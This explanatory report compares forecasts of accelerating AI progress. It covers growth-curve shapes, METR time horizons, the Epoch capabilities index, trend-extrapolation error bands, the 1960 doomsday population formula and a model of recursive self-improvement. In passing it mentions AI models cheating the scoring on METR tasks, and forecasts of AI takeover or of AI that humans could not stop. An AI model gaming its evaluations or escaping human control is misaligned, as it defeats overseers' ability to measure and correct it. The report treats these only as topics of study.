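# Forecasts of accelerating AI progress: how far to trust them and how to weigh rival hypotheses

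## Four hypotheses about AI's future and the terms needed to compare them

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of how capable AI systems will become, how quickly, and how this will affect work, the economy and human safety. Forecasters extend measured trends, model the computing power that goes into AI, survey researchers, and run prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Their results differ widely, and a lack of information only partly explains why. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

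For example, on 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that progress at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own help. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, responded that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", one of several such reactions that Mother Jones collected. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published thirteen days later, showed a much smaller speed-up. The company's internal capability index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with an outside estimate of 14 since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46%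 коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This encouraged critics of the idea that AI progress will run away. The technology writer Ramez Naam went further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the field's best-known exponential charts are wrong about real work.

Each chart covers about a year of test scores at one company. Over so short a period, steady growth, runaway growth and the early part of a slowdown look much alike, so picking the more impressive chart won't settle the question. The charts also don't show how AI affects jobs or safety, which is what most readers want to know.

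### Four ways to grow

*Linear* growth adds the same amount at every step. *Exponential* growth, a term people often use loosely for any fast growth, adds the same percentage at every step, so the *doubling time* (the time the quantity takes to double) stays the same. In *hyperbolic* growth, the percentage rises as the quantity rises, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An *S-curve*, or logistic curve, starts out exponential, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling.

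The numbers below are invented. All four quantities start at 100 and reach 130 after one step.

| Step | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve (ceiling 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 2 | 160 | 169 | 173 | 165 |
| 4 | 220 | 286 | 338 | 247 |
| 6 | 280 | 483 | 800 | 329 |
| 8 | 340 | 816 | 2,700 | 396 |
| 10 | 400 | 1,379 | 21,600 | 441 |

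At step *t*, the linear column is 100 + 30*t*, the exponential one is 100 × 1.3^*t*, and the hyperbolic one is 100 / (1 − *t*/12)³. After two steps the values range from 160 to 173, and a small measurement error would hide the difference. After ten, the hyperbolic value is more than fifteen times the exponential one. At step 12 the hyperbolic formula divides by zero. No real quantity becomes infinite, so anyone who forecasts hyperbolic growth also has to believe that something stops it, and the argument is then about how large the quantity gets first.

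The S-curve is harder to recognize early. Its percentage growth falls from the first step, but the amount it adds per step keeps increasing until the midpoint, which here comes just after step 4. An observer at step 3 has seen the gains get bigger each time and has no obvious reason to suspect a ceiling.

### What the charts measure

Most arguments about AI growth rest on one of two measures. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A five-hour horizon means that the model can do tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model itself takes. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5,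 an Anthropic model of late 2025, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

A *capability index* is one score per model, combined from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI). The main one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which METR relied on for its estimate of a doubled pace of AI progress.

A straight line on an index chart and an exponential curve on a time-horizon chart can describe the same progress, because a steady gain in ECI points represents exponential growth in capability. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or about once every four months. Growth is faster than exponential only if the index line keeps curving upward.

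### The hypotheses and who holds them

We can divide most of the possibilities by whether the yearly gain in capability falls, holds steady, or keeps rising and, if it holds steady, by how long the effects take to appear.

Under the *plateau hypothesis*, growth in AI capability soon falls well below its 2024–2026 rate, for example to half that rate, or about 7 ECI points a year. AI's effects could still grow, since firms could spend a decade finding uses for models that had stopped improving. The prominent figures closest to this view are Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Both have argued for years that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, won't reach human-level intelligence. Their view doesn't fully match the hypothesis, because even if language models stall, AI capability plateaus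 only if nothing replaces them, and LeCun is trying to build a replacement.

Under the *slow-effects hypothesis*, capability keeps growing at about its 2024–2026 rate, but its effects on work and the economy take decades. Its best-known defenders are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology".

Under the *fast-effects hypothesis*, the same growth in capability transforms work and the economy within about a decade. This report uses fifteen years as the dividing line for forecasts that fall between one decade and two. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher formerly at Epoch AI, comes close to this view. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than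 any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation requires much more than transformation, so on his view the big changes would have to start well before then.

Under the *runaway hypothesis*, the growth rate of AI capability keeps rising through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. He also led work on the best-known scenario of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The team later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, though readers often take the title as a flat prediction. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and co-invented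 a standard method for training chatbots, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three.

Hardly anyone in this debate holds one hypothesis outright. People spread their probability across several and differ over which gets the most. Giving a hypothesis a one-in-three chance is therefore not the same as believing it in the ordinary sense. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no serious chance, but he also worries that people now treat that outcome as the baseline.

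### The remainder

Some futures fit none of the four hypotheses. Growth in capability could step up once and then hold at the new, higher rate. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that progress had sped up about twofold, once at OpenAI in 2024 and once at Anthropic in late 2025, perhaps because the two companies adopted the same training method at different times. Growth could also keep rising for reasons largely unrelated to AI doing research, such as ever larger spending on computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed an unusually large training run and a company catching up with its rivals as possible causes of a single Anthropic model's jump on the index.

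A deliberate slowdown also belongs in the remainder. It would look like a plateau on a chart, but the cause would be people choosing to stop rather than the technology reaching its limits. The remainder also includes outcomes nobody has thought of. Probabilities for the four hypotheses that add up to 100% leave no room for any of these possibilities.

### An older list

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak made an earlier attempt in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023). If AI progress fizzles, the result is AI-Fizzle, in which AI, somewhat like nuclear power, is useful but falls short of early hopes. If it doesn't fizzle, they ask whether civilisation continues in recognisable form. If so, the outcome can be good (Futurama) or bad (AI-Dystopia). If not, it can also be good (Singularia) or bad (Paperclipalypse, in which AI wipes people out).

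AI-Fizzle is close to the plateau hypothesis, and a runaway would most naturally lead to one of the two unrecognisable worlds. The lists differ in the middle, where an industrial-scale revolution counts as Futurama if it goes well, whether it takes eight years or fifty. Aaronson and Barak classified futures by outcome, which is sensible for thinking about what to hope for or fear. Their list is less useful to someone looking at two charts in November 2026, because no index score can distinguish Futurama from AI-Dystopia, whereas growth rates can be checked within a year or two.

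The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* divides the possibilities more as this report does. It starts from the finding that METR's time horizons had begun doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven. At least one of three things must then be true: models could max out the benchmarks without becoming generally intelligent, the faster pace is temporary, or the trend holds. If the pace is temporary and the slowdown is deep enough, the plateau hypothesis is correct. Models maxing out the benchmarks without becoming generally intelligent would be one way for the slow-effects hypothesis to come true, since scores would rise while office work changed little.

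### What a forecast assumes, and what it is about

Most of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Christiano's one in three holds "absent any slowing down", Patel's wording as quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. That condition may not hold. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the pace of improvement, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Suppose a reader accepts Christiano's figure but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown strong enough to rule out superintelligence within the year. The reader's probability of superintelligence within the year is then 0.7 × 1/3, or about 23%. If the slowdown happens and superintelligence doesn't arrive, that doesn't show Christiano's forecast was wrong, because the forecast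 assumed no slowdown.

There is also the matter of what the forecast is *about*. A forecast of capability, a forecast of social effect and a forecast of danger are three different claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, keeps them apart in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. On capability, he gives 50% to AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. On social effect, he gives 50% to a gap of less than ten years between that point and AI actually doing half of those jobs. On danger, he gives 50% to a gap of less than ten years between that same AI and the point where humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. (Whether any AI would want to is yet another question.)

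These need not arrive in a fixed order. Alexander's median gap between human-level AI and AI smarter than the top human geniuses is four years. His gap for adoption is longer, so he expects superhuman systems while most offices are still getting used to earlier ones. AI could also become dangerous before it has large economic effects. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that Christiano puts the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His estimate depends on whether people can keep control of AI, so a reader could accept all his claims about capability and still think it too high. Kokotajlo and Erdil have a similar disagreement about how well future AIs would treat people and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

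Survey forecasts can vary widely with how the milestone is defined. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the economic deployment that automation requires. That can't fully explain it, because respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. A good part of the gap probably comes from asking about "tasks" in one question and "occupations" in the other.

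### Three terms from probability

A *prior* is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence in question. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten starts the morning with a prior of 30% for rain. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If colleagues arrive with wet umbrellas on nine rainy days in ten but only one dry day in ten, wet umbrellas have a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of rain. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

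Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. A 30% chance of rain is odds of 3 to 7, and a likelihood ratio of 9 raises them to 27 to 7, or about 79%. The same calculation shows how far apart Erdil and Kokotajlo are. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence four times as probable if the explosion is coming by then as if it isn't would bring him to even odds, at the edge of Kokotajlo's range.

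Calibration is harder to achieve because most forecasts of advanced AI concern events that haven't happened yet, whereas a weather forecaster gets a result every day. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's basic weaknesses.

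## How a growth trend is fitted and extended

Most of the dates in the debate about AI come from extrapolation, which means fitting a line to past measurements and extending it into the future. Solar panels are a simple example because the record is long and the units, dollars and watts, are clearly defined. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of a watt of solar capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

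The forecaster first chooses a measure, here dollars per watt, and takes its logarithm. On a logarithmic scale every halving covers the same distance, so a price that falls by a constant percentage traces a straight line. The natural logarithm of the solar price fell by 7.75 over those 57 years, or 0.136 a year, which means the price fell about 13% a year and halved roughly every five years. Extending the line another 17 years gives 8 cents a watt in 2030. Finally, the forecaster adds an error band, the range expected to contain the true value with a stated probability.

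The forecast depends on which years the line is fitted to. Since 1980 the price has fallen by only about 10% a year, and a forecaster who fits the line to that period alone gets 14 cents for 2030. Both lines are fitted to real data, so choosing the period is a judgement call. The same choice arises in AI forecasting, where it matters much more.

### Choosing the measure

Farmer and Lafond complain that units which keep their meaning over time are hard to find throughout technological forecasting. A watt was the same thing in 2013 as in 1956, but televisions, which are in their data, changed. AI is a particularly bad case. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that calling progress "exponential" or a new model "a big leap" requires a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. He thinks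 no measure of AI has this property.

Percentage scores on a single benchmark are poorly suited to fitting a long trend because they stop at 100. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that AI models also learn to ace each new test almost as soon as it appears, so the scores rise for only a short time.

Epoch AI built its capabilities index, the ECI, to get around this. Epoch assumes that each model has a capability *C*, that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and that the model's score on the benchmark is

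score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce the table of scores. The table has gaps because no model has been tested on every benchmark, but models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one make it possible to compare the difficulty of the two. The fit can therefore place GPT-4 and a model from 2026 on one scale even if no single benchmark suits both.

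On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 scores 27%, one at 150 scores 73%, and one at 170 scores 95%. Another ten points of capability raises the score only to 98%, so the benchmark barely distinguishes between models at this level, and Epoch needs harder benchmarks to estimate their capability.

Epoch sets the units by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, but these numbers are arbitrary. The choice of an S-curve matters more because it determines which steps on the index count as equal, and a trend that looks straight with this curve could bend with another. Lewis's objection therefore seriously weakens arguments about the shape of the trend. It matters much less for a forecast like "by the end of 2027, a model will complete half of the tasks that take an engineer a month", which will turn out true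 or false whatever scale the index uses.

### How fast the error band widens

In the textbook method, the forecaster fits a line and treats each year's deviation from it as a one-off. After an unusually expensive year, the forecaster expects the price to drop back to the line. Farmer and Lafond assume that the deviation stays. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + *n*

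where *μ* is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds *μ* for every year ahead. On average this predicted costs better than the fitted line did, especially over short periods.

A forecast like this can miss for two reasons. Shocks pile up, and over τ years they contribute a variance of τ, in units of *K*². The forecaster also has to estimate *μ* from only *m* past yearly changes, and a mistake in *μ* repeats every year, which contributes τ²/*m*. Together they give

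forecast variance ≈ *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

with a further correction for short records, because the forecaster has to estimate *K* as well.

Suppose a product's cost has fallen by about 10% a year for ten years and now stands at 100. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks, and their fit implies shocks of about 10% for this product. For a forecast two years ahead, τ + τ²/*m* is 2 + 4/10, or 2.4. For ten years ahead it is 10 + 100/10, or 20, so the variance is more than eight times as large. The two-year forecast is a cost of 82, with a 95% band from 58 to 116. The ten-year forecast is 37, with a band from 13 to 101, which just includes today's cost.

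Real shocks also tend to carry over from one year to the next, which widens the band. If half of each shock carries over, the ten-year band in this example becomes about 30% wider on the logarithmic scale.

At ten years, half of the forecast's variance comes from not knowing the slope. That share depends on how long the forecast is relative to the data. Projecting the pace of AI since 2024 out to 2036 means making a ten-year forecast from two to three years of data, so the uncertainty about the slope is about four times as large as the uncertainty from accumulated shocks. Measuring today's models better would hardly reduce the forecast's uncertainty.

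### How well simple trends have done

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only earlier data. They began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, transistors, beer and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead.

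The error bands held up well. After Farmer and Lafond adjusted for how noisy each technology was and how far ahead each forecast reached, the errors for very different products followed the same distribution. The plain formula did surprisingly well, and its match to the errors was good once they assumed that successive shocks were correlated strongly enough. Trends sometimes broke, but not sharply or often enough to ruin the forecasts.

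To decide which technologies had improved, Farmer and Lafond used the whole record, including years that a forecaster in the past couldn't have seen. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled could fail that test and be left out. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They report that their basic results change little when they remove various data, but the sample still consists mostly of technologies that kept getting cheaper. It therefore doesn't show how often a promising trend ends early, which matters for judging the plateau hypothesis.

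Forecasters can also extrapolate against cumulative production instead of time. Under Wright's law, from 1936, each doubling of the total number of units ever produced cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared several such rules on nearly the same data, and Farmer and Lafond report that Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law (a constant percentage improvement per year) performed best, with roughly equal results. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two rules' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

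The two rules agree because production often grows exponentially too. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then the cost falls 20% every two years, and the fall appears to depend on time alone. The rules give different forecasts when production slows. If a doubling started to take four years, Wright's law would predict half the pace of improvement, while a forecast based on time alone would still predict a 20% fall every two years. Spending on computing power for AI has also grown exponentially, so anyone who extends a trend in AI capability over time is assuming that this growth will continue.

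Simple trends have a good record against experts as well. Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections from large energy and climate models of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs fell by about 15% a year. Extending the long-run 10% annual fall in panel prices would also have underestimated the decline, but by far less. Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

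It's reasonable to expect an established AI trend to continue for the next year or two unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. The case for extending the same trend by ten years is much weaker.

### Did Moore's law hold because firms planned by it?

Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and he predicted that this would continue. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* credits Moore's law with holding for more than 50 years. Growth did remain exponential, but Moore changed the predicted rate in 1975, when he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Over two decades, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by about a million, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about a thousand.

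From the 1990s, the chip industry published shared roadmaps of what the next generations of chips would require and when. These let equipment makers develop the right machines in time and software companies write programs for computers that didn't exist yet. A chipmaker that fell behind the schedule risked losing its customers. A trend is more likely to continue if everyone in an industry invests on the assumption that it will.

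Planning can't be the whole explanation. Hard drives also improved exponentially, although their capacity depends on different physics from transistor density. Polyethylene and acrylic fibre makers had no famous law to live up to, and their products still got cheaper at a fairly steady rate. I'm partly guessing, but planning probably did more to keep chip progress regular than to create it.

AI now has a similar feedback loop. AI companies have competed to beat one another's scores on METR's time-horizon chart, and The Indian Express describes hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping the chart's line rising. Companies have already committed much of the money, which makes the trend more likely to continue in the short run, but a loss of confidence among investors could break it suddenly. Competition over scores also makes the chart a less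 neutral measure of how capable the models are.

### How METR gets a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the chart, which is based on the idea that the time a human expert needs for a task predicts quite well whether an AI model will succeed at it. METR thinks this is because AI agents often have the skills for each step but fail at stringing many steps together.

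The first step is to time people doing the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. The original tasks ranged from single steps that take a second to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

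These times can be wrong in either direction. Leaving out people who failed probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But the people METR hires are new to each project, and someone who already knew it would finish sooner. METR believes that on balance its times are too long for a typical expert. The bigger worry is the longest tasks. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

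Next, METR runs the AI model on every task six times and checks for runs in which it cheated the scoring. It then fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*), so it depends on the steepness, *b*. If *b* were 2, the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon. The previous section's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, imply a *b* of about 0.6. Success falls off so gradually that it reaches 80% only on tasks less than a tenth as long as those at 50%. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which shouldn't be taken literally.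 METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

A model's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

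Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the chart doesn't address reliability. His objection is fair for anyone who wants to hand work over to an AI, but it matters less for the growth rate, because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

### Why the chart ran out at 16 hours

To find the point where a model's success rate drops to one half, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. In early 2026 it started to run out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is almost four doublings above the bottom, which is about a year's progress at the recent pace. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

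In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Beyond that point, a model's estimated horizon depends on a few very long tasks, most of which no one has timed, and on the assumed shape of the curve. Marcus noted that estimates at the 80% level were still well below that limit. The 80% line is therefore worth watching when the 50% line gets too close to 16 hours.

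### From five hours to a month

In January, METR (2026) revised the test in *Time Horizon 1.1*, re-estimating 14 of the 33 models on a larger set of tasks. It estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. METR also gave three doubling times, which differ only in how far back the fit goes.

A working month is 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. That is about 31 times 320 minutes, or just under five doublings. The table extends each trend line from the release of Opus 4.5 in late November 2025.

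| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon in early September 2026 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours | February 2027 |

The last column spans 17 months, entirely because of the choice of starting year. Errors in the starting level change the forecast much less. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was 20% lower, the trend starts a third of a doubling lower and reaches the one-month horizon one to two months later.

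Fitting the trend to all the data since 2019 gives a steadier estimate, but most of that data describes models that companies built differently from current ones. Starting in 2024 shows the current pace, with more noise. The choice depends on why the pace changed. *METR Time Horizons* links the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Companies were quickly raising the share of computing power they used for it, and the post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share was large.

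Earlier forecasts show how much the choice matters. In March 2025, METR's extrapolation put the one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Less than a year later, even the slowest line in the table reached that horizon before late 2028. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster started from the long-run trend, which gave a horizon of a bit less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours in case the faster pace was real, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. A month later, METR published its figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

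### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new test includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old test. The models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

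*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, which allows a rough test of the table. If a work week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon was between the middle line's 24 hours and the fastest line's 48, and closer to the fastest. It also reached the forecaster's 80th percentile for the end of the year almost four months early. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September, it will reach one month in about April 2027.

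This is decent evidence that the faster pace lasted through most of 2026, but it is one approximate number from a changed test. It also depends on estimates of how long people would need for the longest tasks. If those estimates are double the true times, Astra's true horizon is closer to 20 hours, and the April date moves back by three or four months. Naam's objection about real work applies to this number too.

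For dates in 2027, the two lines differ by about a year. The gap grows very quickly after that. By November 2030, the line fitted to data since 2019 reaches tasks that take a person less than two working years, while the line fitted to data since 2024 reaches tasks that take about 4,000 working years.

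## Growth that feeds on itself

The trend lines in the previous section all rise at a constant percentage rate. The runaway hypothesis requires that rate to keep rising, and the usual argument for it is a feedback loop. The most famous attempt to predict when such a runaway would happen concerned human population. In *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a formula to two thousand years of world population, and it gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world population is a little over 8 billion.

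Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up, so their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought humans might be an exception because they communicate. More people can join forces more effectively against nature, and their number can then grow faster. The article therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with the population, *N*:

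growth rate = *a* × *N*^(1/*k*)

The yearly increase is the growth rate times the population, so d*N*/d*t* = *a* × *N*^(1 + 1/*k*). Dividing both sides by *N*^(1 + 1/*k*) and integrating gives

*N*^(−1/*k*) = (*a*/*k*) × (*t*₀ − *t*)

where *t*₀ is a constant to estimate from the data. Solving for *N* gives

*N* = *C* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

with *C* = (*k*/*a*)^*k*. In the year *t*₀ the formula divides by zero.

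The growth rate is *k*/(*t*₀ − *t*). If *k* is close to 1, the population grows by 1% a year a century before *t*₀, 2% a year fifty years before it and 10% a year ten years before it. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

Von Foerster and colleagues found 24 independent estimates of past world population, covering about a hundred generations. The best fit was *C* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.99 and *t*₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The team calculated that Napoleon, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

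The year came from the fit, and .87 of a year does fall in mid-November, but naming a day was a joke because the margin of error was eleven years wide. Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the 13th was also von Foerster's birthday. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't believe in an infinite population and used the equation to argue for birth control. The article proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to slightly more than two children.

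### Where the formula went wrong

For 2000, the formula gives 1.79 × 10¹¹ / 26.87^0.99, or 6.9 billion people. The table compares the formula's results for 2000 and three other years with approximate actual populations.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

In 1980 the world's population was larger than the doomsday formula predicted, but its growth rate had already peaked, at about 2% a year in the late 1960s. The rate has since fallen to about 1%, while the formula required 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020.

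The physicist Yakovenko looks for hyperbolic growth by plotting 1 divided by the population. If *k* is 1, this plot is a straight line that falls to zero at the date when the population would become infinite. From about 1800 to 2000 the line is nearly straight and would reach zero in 2030. Growth before 1700 was also faster than exponential, but it followed a much slower curve, so no single hyperbola fits the whole two thousand years. Yakovenko attributes the change of pace around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. After 2000 the points bend away from the line. He dates this break three decades after the peak in the growth rate because he looks at total population rather than its growth rate.

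Yakovenko argues that the break came because the characteristic time of growth, *t*₀ − *t*, had shrunk to about a human lifetime and couldn't get much shorter. This is only partly convincing. The populations of several countries have grown by more than 3% a year for long periods, so it was biologically possible for the world's population to grow faster than it ever did. The feedback loop broke because people who were richer, healthier and better educated had fewer children. Food and knowledge kept increasing, but they no longer increased the population at the old rate. Yakovenko also predicts that population will peak in 2030 and then decline, but that date depends on the symmetrical curve he chose to replace the hyperbola. The United Nations' medium scenario puts the peak in the mid-2080s.

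World economic output has a similar history. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a related equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of output going back to 10,000 BCE. His median date for infinite output was 2047. This result isn't independent evidence for runaway growth, because output grew mainly through population for most of that period. Growth in recent decades has also been slower than the equation implied.

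For most of history, extra output fed extra people, some of whom had new ideas. Falling birth rates broke that link. AI might restore it, because a company with more money can buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them, without waiting the twenty years it takes a person to grow up.

### The same loop in AI research

Suppose AI systems did all the research on AI, using a fixed stock of chips. Their research improves *software quality*, the capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. If software quality doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the systems find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work.

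Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as much effort as the one before, but the AI workforce has also doubled, so it takes the same time. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes only 1.41 times as much effort as the one before, and the doubled workforce finishes it in 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort, and the doubled workforce needs twice as long to finish it.

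In the run below, the first doubling always takes one year. The other entries are the total number of years until software quality has doubled the stated number of times.

| Doublings | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.4 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 31 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Infinitely many | never | never | 5.6 | 3.4 |

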